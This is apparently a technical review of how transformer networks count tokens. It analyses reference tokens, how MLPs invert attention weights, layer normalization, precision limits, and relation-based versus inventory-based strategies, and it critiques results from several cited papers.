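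Compiled networks do not show that training would produce the same weights. Lindner and colleagues saw one difference when they compressed a compiled sorting network by freezing its weights and training only a matrix that squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. The difference came from the variable that `selector_width` had computed, the number of tokens that belong before the current one. The compiled network stored this count as a one-hot vector, but the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number, even though the training penalized differences from the original layers.

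Later work makes the compiled models more realistic or the language more restrictive. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses an existing method to convert Tracr-compiled networks into networks whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) defines RASP-L, a version of RASP without some operations that a transformer can represent but may not easily learn. RASP-L keeps `selector_width`, but a program can only compare the count with positions or other counts, or increase or decrease it by one. One reason the paper gives for such restrictions is that the transformer implementation needs weights that grow linearly with sequence length.

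*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) proves that a version of RASP called C-RASP can recognize exactly the same sets of strings as a logic with counting. It also compiles formulas of that logic into softmax transformers with a causal mask and a BOS token.

Recovering a program from a trained network gives more direct evidence about learning. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a small trained transformer as a very long program in a dialect of RASP that keeps the softmax. They then remove every part they can without changing the predictions much. They count the extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the short program matches the network's predictions at every position that matters for the task.

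For one task, Huang and colleagues trained one-layer and four-layer networks to find the most frequent letter in a string. The networks' full programs had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively, and both reduced to three lines. The short program averages over the tokens and outputs the letter with the largest proportion. It doesn't use a reference token or invert anything, because the letter with the largest proportion also has the largest count.

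Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On algorithmic tasks such as copying and sorting, the method recovered programs from the networks that handled the longer inputs and failed on the networks that did not. On formal languages, it succeeded for nine of the 14 languages where networks handled the longer inputs. The networks for the remaining five may use some other method, or they may use a short program that the extraction misses, for instance because their layer normalization is hard to simplify. For one of the nine, a network trained on nested brackets, the recovered program uses the BOS token as a reference and compares its share of the average with the shares of the opening and closing brackets.

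## Recovering a whole number from an attention weight

A network that has to output a count, rather than just find the most frequent letter, must undo the softmax's division. If the BOS token gets the same score as a match, the MLP has to recover the count c from the attention weight x = 1/(c + 1).

This is hard for large counts because their inputs lie close together. The outputs for c and c + 1 differ by

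1/(c + 1) − 1/(c + 2) = 1/((c + 1)(c + 2))

which is 0.17 between c = 1 and c = 2 but about 0.0001 between c = 100 and c = 101. Around c = 100 the MLP therefore has to stretch differences in x by a factor of about 10,000, and it stretches errors in x by the same factor. An error of 0.00005 is enough to shift the decoded count by a half and make it round to the wrong number.

### Inverting the weight with ReLU units

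A hidden unit that outputs max(0, z) for some weighted input z is called a ReLU unit. A sum of such units has a graph made of straight segments, and each unit can add one bend. For counts from 0 to 3, the inputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the function

g(x) = 6 − 12x + 6·max(0, x − 1/3) + 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

returns 0, 1, 2 and 3. For the three a's in "a b a a", x is 1/4, both maxima are 0, and g(x) = 6 − 3 = 3. Counting up to C in this way takes C units, one for the initial slope and one for each bend.

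Thresholds are another option. Two ReLU units can form a step, (max(0, x − t) − max(0, x − t − ε))/ε, which is 0 below t and 1 above t + ε. With one such step between each pair of neighbouring inputs, subtracting the sum of the steps from C gives c. This takes 2C units, but small errors in x don't change the result as long as x stays between the same two steps. Tracr's compiled MLP also uses intervals around the possible values of x.

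Neither MLP works beyond the counts it covers. For inputs below 1/(C + 1), the last segment of the first MLP continues in a straight line and reaches 2C at x = 0. With C = 100, it outputs about 150 when the true count is 200, and it never outputs more than 200. The threshold version stays at 100. So a network can fail on long inputs even if its attention is perfectly uniform, because training never included counts that large.

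### CountAttend and the width of the MLP

Yehudai and colleagues worked out what this inversion requires in CountAttend, where a tag on the last token carries 1/c to the MLP. Here c is the number of times that token appears among the n tokens, so it ranges from 1 to n.

For each possible count k, the MLP uses four ReLU units to build a plateau of height k between 1/(k + 1/2) and 1/(k − 1/2). The input 1/c falls only on the plateau of height c. The construction needs one layer and one head and works for any vocabulary size, but the MLP needs 4n units for n tokens, so the 2,048 hidden units of the original transformer would be enough for 512 tokens.

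Yehudai and colleagues also claim that no MLP can do much better. According to their lemma, an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units that stays within 1/2 of the function 1/x, for all x from 1/n to 1, needs Ω(n) units, a number that grows at least in proportion to n. Their proof uses the fact that the graph of such an MLP has at most two straight segments per unit. They assert that no segment can stretch from a count of k − 3 to a count of k, for any k, which would mean that the number of segments, and so the number of units, has to grow with n.

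That assertion is true only for small k. For a segment that spans w counts, the inequality in the proof simplifies to w² + 2w ≥ 4k, and w = 3 satisfies it only up to k = 3. At larger k, a segment can span more counts. For example, the line y = 210 − 11,000x passes through the points for 100 and 110 and is within 0.24 of every count in between.

The line through the points for counts a and b deviates from 1/x by at most (√b − √a)², and lowering the line by half that amount halves the largest error. One segment is enough between a and b if √b − √a is less than 1, because the error is then below 1/2 and rounding gives the right count. About √n segments can therefore cover every count up to n, which is roughly 100 units for n = 10,000. The same formula shows that far fewer than √n segments would not be enough.

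The width therefore has to grow with the context, and Yehudai and colleagues are right that an MLP of fixed size can't invert arbitrarily large counts. But the width can grow much more slowly than in their lemma. An MLP with so few segments, however, uses up the whole rounding margin of 1/2 and leaves no room for errors in the attention weights. Deeper MLPs can produce more segments from fewer units, though Yehudai and colleagues note that the depth would still have to grow with log n.

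### Imperfect matching

Real heads also give some weight to tokens that don't match. Suppose the BOS token and the c matching tokens share one score, and the other N − c tokens score lower by a gap T. The head outputs

x = 1/(1 + c + (N − c)·e^(−T))

and the exact inverse, 1/x − 1, gives c + (N − c)·e^(−T). Rounding returns the right count if the extra term is below 1/2, which requires

T > ln(2(N − c))

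The gap has to exceed about 7.6 for N = 1,000 and c = 3, and about 14.5 for a million tokens.

The proof for CountAttend gives a similar condition. Its token embeddings have length 1, a matching token scores T, and a non-matching one scores at most T·J, where J is the largest dot product between the embeddings of two different tokens. The gap is therefore at least T(1 − J), so the proof needs T to be at least ln(2n)/(1 − J). The required T is twice as large at J = 1/2 as at J = 0, which is one reason crowded embeddings make counting harder. Yehudai and colleagues add that training in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic may not reach such large weights.

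If all inputs have the same length, a smaller gap can be enough. With T = 5 and N = 1,000, the inverse gives about 0.993c + 6.74. The estimates for neighbouring counts are still almost one unit apart, and an MLP can learn to subtract 6.74. But if the same network receives 2,000 tokens, its answers will be about 6.7 too high. This calculation assumes that all non-matching tokens have the same score. If their scores differ, the error also depends on which tokens are in the input.

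The problem gets worse as inputs grow. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) argues that in a context of L tokens, individual attention weights shrink toward the order of 1/L under any normalization whose formula doesn't take L into account, such as softmax. Once the leaked weight is much larger than the weight on the matches, a counting head's output mostly reflects the length of the text.

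The reference token's score also has to be accurate, because a change in λ rescales the decoded count. The resulting error is proportional to the count, and at c = 100 an error of 0.005 in the score is about enough to change the rounded answer. Leakage, by contrast, mainly affects small counts in long texts.

### Choosing the weight of the reference token

The crowding of large counts depends on λ, the weight of the reference token relative to one match. For general λ, the output is λ/(λ + c), and the step between c and c + 1 is

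λ / ((λ + c)(λ + c + 1))

As *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* points out, this step is about 1/λ for counts far below λ and about λ/c² for counts far above it. The best λ for a given count follows by derivation from the formula. Dividing numerator and denominator by λ turns the step into

1 / (λ + 2c + 1 + c(c + 1)/λ)

The step depends on λ only through the sum λ + c(c + 1)/λ, and it is largest when this sum is smallest, at λ = √(c(c + 1)). The best reference weight is therefore roughly the count c, and the largest step is about 1/(4c + 2). At c = 100 this is 0.0025, about 26 times the step for λ = 1.

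| Step between | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.17 | 0.076 | 0.0097 | 0.0010 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.0076 | 0.024 | 0.0082 | 0.0010 |
| 100 and 101 | 0.000097 | 0.00082 | 0.0025 | 0.00083 |
| 1,000 and 1,001 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000098 | 0.000083 | 0.00025 |

Heads with different λ can distinguish counts in different ranges. A head keeps at least about a third of the best possible step for counts between a tenth of its λ and ten times its λ. Two heads, with λ = 10 and λ = 1,000, would therefore cover the counts from 1 to 10,000. A large λ is easy to reach, since λ = 1,000 only requires the BOS token to score 6.9 higher than a match. This does not show that training would divide the counts between heads in this way.

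If λ is much larger than every count, the network may not need an MLP at all. The weight on the matching tokens is c/(λ + c), and multiplying it by λ gives

λc/(λ + c) = c − c²/(λ + c)

For counts up to L, the error stays below 1/2 if λ = 2L². With L = 100, λ is 20,000, which gives the BOS token a score advantage of 9.9. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* shows that the head doesn't have to ignore non-matching tokens at this λ, because they are too few to matter next to the BOS token's weight. The paper also proves that λ has to grow as L² for any linear read-out whose output rounds correctly, with a minimum of about 2,450 for L = 100. The large λ makes the steps in attention weight between successive counts nearly equal, but each step is only about 1/λ, so the read-out has to amplify them by a factor of about 20,000.

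Such a large λ is hard to reach by training. In the paper's experiments with counts up to 250, networks of this kind reached about 99% accuracy on held-out inputs after 20 million updates, but only one of six rounded correctly on every possible input. The networks' vectors quickly grew to the length the theory requires, while λ lagged far behind.

A network can also give each possible count its own score and choose the highest, as the decoders of Golkar and colleagues did. When the count is c, the matching tokens receive a total attention weight of t_c = c/(λ + c). If the head outputs t, the score 2·t_c·t − t_c² is highest for the count whose t_c is closest to t. Each score is a linear function of t, so this method needs no MLP and works for any λ with small parameters. But the correct count's score exceeds its neighbour's by only the square of the difference between their t_c values, which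 is about 0.00000001 for λ = 1 and c = 100.

*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* trained classifiers like this on heads with layer normalization after the attention. When the maximum count rose from 100 to 1,000, the smallest winning margin fell from about 0.001 to 0.000001, and only one of three runs at 1,000 classified every input correctly. Training failed unless the network could also learn a multiplier that enlarged the differences between scores. A classifier must also store a vector for every count, while a linear read-out needs only one.

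### Layer normalization and inputs longer than those in training

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, rescales the result to a fixed length, and applies a learned gain and bias to each entry. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) gave early evidence that this step and the softmax both hurt counting. A one-layer encoder received a grid of cells in ten colours and had to output, for each cell, how many cells shared its colour, or 0 if the cell had the background colour. It was trained on grids from 1×1 to 6×6 and tested on larger ones.

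| Network | 6×6 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.5% | 25.4% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| No softmax, no layer normalization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No softmax, normalization in the attention part | 99.97% | 80.9% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| No softmax, normalization in the feed-forward part | 97.5% | 40.5% | 28.3% | 34.1% |

The network without either operation stayed at 100% up to grids of 100×100. It gave each cell of the same colour a weight of about 0.23, so the head's output was 0.23c, and a linear layer only had to divide by 0.23 to recover c.

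Layer normalization can erase the count, much as the softmax does. It gives the same output for a vector with a 5 in one entry and zeros elsewhere as for a vector with a 7 in that entry. Networks with layer normalization therefore needed another way to represent the count. When the normalization was in the feed-forward part, the network learned to keep the standard deviation of its vectors at about 0.001, so that the division by the standard deviation and the learned gain cancelled out. On 12×12 grids the standard deviation was often higher, and when it was, the predictions were usually wrong.

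Ouellette and colleagues concluded that the softmax makes it impossible to count all the tokens in parallel, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They describe no reference token in their setup, and without one the softmax removes the count. They also never tested the softmax without layer normalization, and their standard network had a different MLP from the others, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the softmax. Weiss and colleagues trained a one-layer softmax network with a BOS token, and it reached 100% on histograms, though its test inputs were no longer than its training inputs.

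A reference token can preserve the count through layer normalization. Suppose the matching tokens and the BOS token write values of equal length in perpendicular directions. The head's output then contains the two directions in the ratio c to λ, because the softmax's denominator cancels. Rescaling the vector doesn't change this ratio, so the output's angle from the BOS direction remains arctan(c/λ).

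*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* finds that normalization after the attention can make counting easier for a head with a linear read-out. Without normalization, the output is divided by a quantity proportional to 1 + c/λ, and with it, by one proportional to √(1 + (c/λ)²). When c/λ is 0.1, these expressions equal 1.1 and about 1.005, so normalization keeps the output closer to a straight line. In an experiment that capped the length of every trainable vector at 100, heads with this normalization and a learned gain counted correctly up to 2,000, while heads without normalization counted correctly up to 100.

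The placement of the normalization matters, however. Normalization before the attention, without a learned gain, limits how far apart the scores can be and so limits λ. In the paper's model, which has no learned query or key matrices, this rules out correct rounding for inputs of 111 tokens or more when d = 16. Learned query and key matrices or a learned gain remove the limit, so the limit probably matters little for ordinary transformers. Chiang and Cholak had already found a case in which normalization helps. Their transformer for deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s becomes less confident as inputs get longer, and layer normalization restores its confidence.

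Yehudai and colleagues later trained small transformers on sequences of 50 tokens and tested them on up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as the sequences exceeded 50. The networks used layer normalization, but they also learned a separate embedding for each position, and training never updated the embeddings for positions beyond the training length. The experiment therefore can't show whether the attention, the MLP or the position embeddings caused the failure.

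### Limited-precision arithmetic

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, and the spacing halves with each lower power of two. The finer spacing near zero helps distinguish small weights such as 1/(c + 1). If the network stores this weight by itself, counts up to 189 all round to different values, but 190 rounds to the same value as 189.

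The residual stream can lose much more, because a head adds its output to whatever is already there. If the sum lies between 1 and 2, a head with λ = 1 can no longer reliably separate neighbouring counts from c = 10 onward, since the step from 10 to 11 is 1/132. With the best λ for each count, the limit rises to about 31. A network can separate larger counts by spreading the count over many entries of the vector.

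A larger λ makes the steps larger relative to rounding errors of a fixed size, like those in the residual stream. But it also makes each step a smaller fraction of the output, 1/(λ + c + 1). When the network stores the weight by itself, rounding errors are proportional to the weight, so a small λ is better.

Barbero and colleagues prove a more general result about sequences that differ only in how often the last token repeats. If the effect of position fades with distance, adding one more copy of the last token changes the final representation by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. At any finite precision, the representations with and without the extra copy eventually become identical, so the model can't give different counts for the two sequences. Barbero and colleagues add that quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to make it faster, would make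 this happen at shorter lengths.

They also measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the ones in a string of ones, and compared its last-layer representations for strings that differed by a single 1. At a length of about 50, the difference was already close to the limit of machine precision. Strings of random digits had to be longer before the difference became that small. The measurement shows that the last layer had almost no information left to distinguish the two counts, but not whether the information was lost in the attention, the normalization or the rounding. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well separated.

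## Two ways to count every token: matching and inventory

A softmax network can also count without a reference token if every input has the same length and the MLP is large enough. Behrens and colleagues distinguish two strategies for the histogram task, in which the network outputs the count of the token at each position. In relation-based counting, the attention head compares the current token with all the others, and the result depends on how many match, not on which token it is. The MLP needs only one hidden unit to read this result. In inventory-based counting, the head averages the whole input and the MLP looks up the current token's share, which takes one hidden unit for each of the m tokens in the vocabulary.

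### Six tokens under both strategies

For the input "A B D D B B" from a vocabulary of A, B, C and D, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3.

For relation-based counting, Behrens and colleagues give the token types perpendicular embeddings of length 1 and make the BOS embedding the sum of all of them. The attention score is then 1 between two copies of a token, 1 between any token and the BOS token, and 0 between different tokens. After the softmax, a match has e ≈ 2.718 times the weight of a non-match, and the BOS token's weight at a position with c matches is

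a = e / ((c + 1)·e + (N − c))

With N = 6 this is 0.260 for the A, 0.224 for each D and 0.196 for each B. The hidden unit takes the dot product of its input with the BOS embedding and subtracts 1, which gives a·(m − 1) + 1. This is 1.78 for the A, 1.67 for each D and 1.59 for each B. Non-matching tokens keep a large part of the weight, but each count still produces its own value because N is always 6.

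The output layer then gives each of the six possible counts a score that is a linear function of the hidden unit's output, and the model predicts the count with the highest score. This avoids inverting 1/x, so one hidden unit is enough.

For inventory-based counting, the head gives every token a weight of 1/6, so its output holds the proportions of the four types: 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B, 0 for C and 1/3 for D. The residual connection then adds the embedding of the current token, so at a B the B entry rises to 3/2. Each hidden unit takes one entry and subtracts 1. No proportion exceeds 1, so the units for A, C and D output zero, and the unit for B outputs 1/2. Multiplying by 6 gives the count, 3. At a D, the unit for D outputs 1/3, which gives a count of 2. At the A, the unit for A outputs 1/6, which gives a count of 1.

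The factor of 6 is the length of the input, so this network only works for inputs of six tokens.

With 32 token types, d = 32 and ten possible counts, the relation-based MLP has 53 parameters and the inventory-based one has 1,386. But the relation-based model also needs 2,048 parameters for the attention matrices that compare tokens, while a head that always averages all tokens needs almost none.

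### Which networks can use which strategy

Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer, one-head networks on sequences of ten tokens from 32 types. The embedding dimension and the number of hidden units each took 14 values between 1 and 128, with five runs per combination. The networks had no position embeddings or causal mask, and the analysis leaves out layer normalization, as *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* points out. Each run lasted 500 epochs, with 10,000 new sequences per epoch. Ten tokens drawn uniformly from 32 types would seldom repeat more than once or twice, so the researchers used a sampling method that made small and large counts almost equally common.

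The networks differed in how the head computed its weights. Some used dot-product scores, with or without the softmax and with or without a BOS token. Others learned a weight for each pair of positions, regardless of the tokens there. The table lists the hand-built solutions that Behrens and colleagues give for d of at least 32.

| Head | Hidden units | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products, no softmax, with or without BOS | 1 | Relation-based |
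| Dot products, softmax, BOS | 1 | Relation-based |
| Dot products, softmax, no BOS | 32 | Inventory-based |
| Fixed weights, with or without softmax | 32 | Inventory-based |

The trained networks' results broadly matched the table. Networks with a BOS token came close to 100% accuracy once d exceeded 32. Networks with dot products and no softmax did about as well with a single hidden unit, even without a BOS token. Networks with a softmax and no BOS token came close to 100% only when both d and the number of hidden units exceeded the number of token types.

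Without a softmax, the head can count by adding. In the hand-built version, every embedding contains the same extra vector, which raises the score to m + 3 for a match and m + 2 for a non-match. The total along this shared direction is c + 1 + N·(m + 2), and the MLP subtracts the constant 1 + N·(m + 2) to get the count c. At a B in the example, the total is 40 and the constant is 37, so the count is 3.

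With a softmax, the shared direction always has a total weight of 1, so it carries no information about the count. Without a BOS token, only the directions that differ between token types can encode the count, and one hidden unit cannot read all of them.

The softmax network without a BOS token also depends on imperfect matching. If each matching token gets e times the weight of a non-matching token, the copies of the current token together receive 0.35 of the weight for the A in the example, 0.58 for a D and 0.73 for a B, and the MLP can map these different weights to different counts. If the head ignored non-matching tokens, the copies would together receive a weight of 1 for every count.

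### Evidence from inside the trained networks

To see whether trained networks count the way the constructions do, Behrens and colleagues examined the best softmax network with a BOS token and two hidden units (d = 45, 99.9% accuracy). The BOS token's attention weight took a different value for each count, so it served as a proxy for the count. Matching tokens received lower weights than non-matching ones, the reverse of the construction. The BOS weight therefore mostly reflects the number of non-matches, N − c, which is as informative as c when N is always 10. On longer inputs such a network should undercount, because extra non-matching tokens would change the BOS weight in the same way as a lower count.

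They then tested the MLP separately on artificial mixtures of embeddings. Each mixture contained the BOS embedding with a weight between 0 and 1, one letter with the remaining weight, and a second letter in place of the residual connection. The predicted count changed with the BOS weight but not with the choice of letters. This is stronger evidence than an attention pattern because it shows which part of the input the MLP uses. The evidence comes from one network, chosen for its accuracy.

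The same test gave the opposite result for softmax networks without a BOS token and for networks with fixed weights. For these networks, the mixture contained the letters B, C and D in varying proportions, plus one of the three as the residual. The prediction depended strongly on the residual letter's proportion and only weakly on the other two, as a lookup requires.

It is less clear what networks learn when they are large enough for either strategy. Behrens and colleagues examined the singular values of the MLP's input matrix, which show how many directions it responds to and how strongly. Networks that can only use an inventory had 32 large values followed by smaller ones. Networks that can also match tokens often had one value far above the rest, but still showed a small drop after the next 32. These networks may combine both strategies, but Behrens and colleagues leave this open.

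The type of MLP also influences the choice. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer networks with four heads and learned position embeddings on the same task, again with ten tokens and 32 types. They compared an ordinary MLP with a gated one (GLU), which multiplies two projections of its input, and with a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a router sends each token to one of four smaller MLPs. To find where the count appears, they trained a linear classifier to read it from the vectors between the attention and the MLP. They also measured the share of hidden units that respond selectively to particular token types.

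| MLP | Count readable after attention | Token-selective units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 33% |
| MoE | 90% | 50% |
| GLU | 28% | 93% |
| MoE with GLU | 37% | 96% |

All four types solved the task with at least 99% accuracy. Smithline and Mascioli classify the ordinary and MoE networks as relation-based and the gated ones as inventory-based. These labels are approximate, since half of the units in the MoE networks are also token-selective. Without its MLP, each network's accuracy fell to between 10% and 12%.

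The network can learn the task without training both the attention and the MLP. When Smithline and Mascioli froze the attention at its random starting values, the network still reached 98% to 99% accuracy. When they froze a random MLP instead, it reached 94% to 97%. High accuracy on short sequences is therefore weak evidence of which strategy a network uses.

### When token types outnumber dimensions

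At most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions. If the vocabulary has more than d token types, some embeddings must overlap, and a network that reads the amount of one token also picks up some of the tokens that overlap with it. This interference affects the two strategies differently.

Let M be the largest absolute dot product between the unit-length embeddings of two different types. In the inventory solution with fixed weights and ten tokens, the reading for a token that occurs once should be 1, but each of the nine other tokens can shift it by up to M, so it can fall between 1 − 9M and 1 + 9M. For a token that occurs twice, the range is 2 − 8M to 2 + 8M. The two ranges don't overlap if M is below 1/17 ≈ 0.059, or 1/(2N − 3) for N tokens.

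The Welch bound gives the smallest M that m vectors in d dimensions can have:

M ≥ √((m − d) / (d·(m − 1)))

For 32 types this is 0.058 with d = 29 and 0.068 with d = 28, so the inventory solution works with at most three fewer dimensions than types. The relation-based solution without a softmax works with at most two fewer, because it needs one extra dimension for the shared direction.

Combining dot-product scores with an inventory of 32 hidden units is much more robust. Attention now weights each non-matching token by its overlap, and the MLP multiplies by the same overlap again, so each error is at most M². The condition becomes M < 1/3. Behrens and colleagues derive a minimum d from each of these conditions, but not all of their formulas produce the numbers they state.

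| Solution for m = 32, N = 10 | Formula | Result | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, 32 units | m(2N − 3)² / (m − 1 + (2N − 3)²) = 28.9 | 29 | 29 |
| Dot products, no softmax, 1 unit | the same, plus 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Dot products, no softmax, 32 units | m(N − 1) / (m − 1 + N − 1) = 7.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Softmax with BOS, 1 unit | log₂(m + 1), rounded up, plus 2 | 8 | 7 |

With d = 7 the Welch bound is 0.339, just above the limit of 1/3, and with d = 8 it is 0.311. In the last row, 32 types require six binary digits because the construction cannot use the all-zero code. The correction doesn't affect the comparison with the experiments, whose grid included d = 6 and d = 8 but not d = 7.

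The first three rows also assume embeddings that reach the Welch bound, and such embeddings may not exist. Behrens and colleagues did not find any for d = 29 or d = 30. For the third row, they built a working network with d = 12, whose largest overlap was 0.299.

The last row describes a softmax head that suppresses interference. Each token's embedding is the binary code of its number, scaled to length 1, plus two coordinates for the BOS mechanism. The most similar pair is 11110 and 11111, with an overlap of 0.894, so a match scores only 0.106 higher than the closest non-match. The head can widen this gap by multiplying all its scores by a constant. For ten tokens, it separates every count if nine non-matches together weigh less than one match. This requires a score gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, or a multiplier of about 21.

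A larger multiplier allows fewer dimensions. Behrens and colleagues show that d = 4 is enough for any number of token types if two of the dimensions place the types along a quarter circle. The closest neighbours then differ in score by about 1/(2m²), which is smaller than the 1/m the paper states, and 31 types need a multiplier of more than 4,000. They built such a network by hand for this task, but training never produced one.

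They claim a similar result for softmax heads without a BOS token, and their proof refers back to the BOS construction. The analogy is weak because, without BOS, the count comes from the attention weight that leaks to non-matching tokens, so sharpening attention to remove the interference also removes the signal.

Trained softmax networks with a BOS token reached high accuracy with d well below 32. Accuracy in this range varied a lot between runs and was lower when the embeddings were fixed at random values, so learning to arrange the embeddings is part of the solution. Adding a second layer changed little. With 30-token sequences, accuracy fell far short of what the constructions allow, which Behrens and colleagues attribute to training being harder.

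### Longer inputs and the limits of a histogram

Yehudai and colleagues independently made nearly the same division. Their CountAttend construction is a relation-based method, and their "histogram solution" is an inventory. If d is at least m, each type gets its own coordinate, a head with equal scores collects the histogram, and an MLP with d hidden units picks out the entry for the last token. They write the head's output as a sum, but a softmax head outputs the average, so the network must still multiply it by the input length n.

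They also prove that if m is at least 2d, some inputs produce an error of at least order √n. By the Welch bound, two embeddings then overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). If half of the input consists of one of these tokens and half of the other, the reading for either is wrong by at least

n / (2·√(2d − 1))

The √n comes from setting n equal to d. For a fixed d, the error grows in proportion to n, and it is about 44 for d = 64 and n = 1,000. This is the worst case for an MLP that reads the count as a plain dot product. If the 500 other tokens all had different types and random embeddings, their overlaps would partly cancel, giving a typical error of about √(500/64) ≈ 2.8.

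For general transformers, Yehudai and colleagues give a lower bound on the error for some sequence of N + 1 tokens:

error ≥ N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here L is the number of layers, H the number of heads, R the maximum length of an embedding, K₁ a limit on the size of the value matrices, and K₂ a limit on how fast the MLP's output can change with its input. The argument is that m embeddings crowded into d dimensions must include two that are very close. One sequence repeats the first of these two tokens N times, then ends with it. The other repeats the second token N times, then ends with the first. The correct counts differ by N, but the inputs are almost the same, so a network whose output changes slowly must be wrong by nearly N/2 on one of them.

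For fixed d, m^(1/d) grows with the vocabulary size m. With d = 2, it is 10 for 100 token types and 100 for 10,000. The subtracted term therefore shrinks, and the bound rises toward N/2. The explanation that accompanies the theorem wrongly describes m^(1/d) as approaching 1 as the vocabulary grows. It approaches 1 when d grows and m stays fixed, and then the bound becomes negative and rules nothing out. The conclusion that a growing vocabulary makes counting harder at fixed d still follows from the formula.

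The theorem sets no limit on the query and key matrices, even though large ones can turn a tiny difference between tokens into a large difference in attention. The proof relies on uniform attention, which need not hold for the last token of the mixed sequence. Uniformity isn't needed, however, because the last token averages only over nearly identical vectors, and any weighted average of them is nearly the same. The proof also ignores residual connections, but these only change the constant. The queries and keys therefore don't need to be bounded for these sequences.

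This reasoning fails if some token, such as a BOS token or a tagged position, has a distinct value vector, because a sharp head can then move weight between very different vectors. The four-dimensional network of Behrens and colleagues becomes a counterexample after a small change that gives the BOS token exactly the same score as a match. As the vocabulary grows, the network's query matrix and the precision it needs grow, but it can still answer correctly with R, K₁ and K₂ fixed. The theorem therefore covers only transformers that have neither positions nor a reference token, although Yehudai and colleagues include position embeddings in their definition of a transformer.

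### Finding the most frequent token

An inventory holds every count at once, which a single relation-based head does not. This matters, for example, when the last position must output the count of the most frequent token. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with h heads and b bits of precision can solve this task only if d·h·b is at least of order min(m, n), however large the MLP is.

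In the proof, two people each have a private list of yes-or-no answers and use the transformer to find out whether both have a yes at the same place. Each person writes half of the input, one token per answer. For a yes, they write a token that both people use for that place, and for a no, they write a token used nowhere else. Some token therefore occurs twice exactly when they have a yes in common. By an established theorem, they must exchange at least as many bits as each list has entries. But to run the transformer together, they only need to exchange partial softmax sums and averages, about (d + 2)·h·b bits in all. With one head, d = 64 and 16-bit numbers, this is 1,056 bits, so a single layer fails on some inputs of more than about 2,100 tokens if the vocabulary is large enough.

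A second layer removes this limit, because the first layer can write each token's count at its position and the second can attend to the largest count. One layer is also enough if d = m, because the head can then output the full histogram, but this construction uses an MLP with on the order of m² hidden units.

For deeper networks, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the network's sensitivity to its input must grow with √n and with m^(1/d). They describe the growth with vocabulary size m as polynomial, but the exponent is only 1/d. With d = 64, the factor m^(1/d) − 1 in their proof rises from 0.11 for 1,000 types to 0.18 for 50,000. Vocabulary size therefore has only a weak effect on this bound at realistic sizes.

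### Training with larger vocabularies

Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to count a given token, with d between 16 and 64, sequences of 50 to 200 tokens, and vocabularies of 16 to 512 types. They divided the average error by the expected count, because larger vocabularies lead to smaller counts, which would make the task look easier. They compared the networks with a baseline that always guesses the mean.

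The error rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, and more slowly for larger d, until it reached the baseline. Adding layers and heads delayed this rise but did not prevent it. These trends fit the idea that crowded embeddings make counting harder, but they do not establish the sharp transition at m = d that the paper claims. The networks of Behrens and colleagues had already counted short sequences well with d below m.

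Also, a network that meets the baseline may still be able to count. With 50 tokens and 512 types, and a query token that always occurs at least once, the correct answer is 1 about 90% of the time. A network that always answers 1 would do well, and few training examples have any other answer.

Performance was much worse on the most-frequent-token task. Networks with three layers and three heads, trained on 50 tokens, barely beat the baseline even with 16 types, where d was at least as large as m and a solution exists. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that transformers are poorly suited to comparing many counts at once.

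Another experiment gives evidence about which strategy the counting networks learned. Yehudai and colleagues trained the networks on 32 types and tested them on 64. Networks with ordinary learned embeddings failed because training never updated the vectors for the new types. Those that received each type as a fixed random vector or a plain number handled the new types, and their error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew. An inventory has no hidden unit for a type absent from training, so the networks with random vectors were probably comparing tokens with one another. However, Yehudai and colleagues did not inspect the attention weights to check this, and a low average error is easier to achieve when a larger vocabulary makes most counts small.

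## Majority and other comparisons of counts

Majority is the task of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Neither count is necessary for this. Let a head attend uniformly to all N tokens, with a value of 1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. If the string has n₁ ones and n₀ zeros, the head outputs

(n₁ − n₀)/N

If each 1 has value +1 and each 0 has value −1, uniform attention outputs the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, divided by the sequence length N. Dividing by N doesn't change the sign, so the output is positive exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s. For example, the string "1 0 1 1" gives 2/4. A linear readout can therefore decide majority by comparing the output with zero, without a reference token or an MLP to invert a fraction.

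Computing the majority also requires less numerical precision than counting. A string with 501 ones and 500 zeros gives an output of about 0.001, while a counting head with λ = 1 would have to distinguish 501 ones from 500 by a difference of about 0.000004 in the weight on its reference token.

### Ties, narrow margins and filler

A tie gives an output of exactly 0 at any length, and the narrowest majority gives 1/N. A readout that works for strings of up to L tokens therefore needs a threshold of at least 0 but below 1/L. A reference token isn't necessary here, but it can help. If the BOS token has a value of −1/2, the head outputs

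(n₁ − n₀ − 1/2)/(N + 1)

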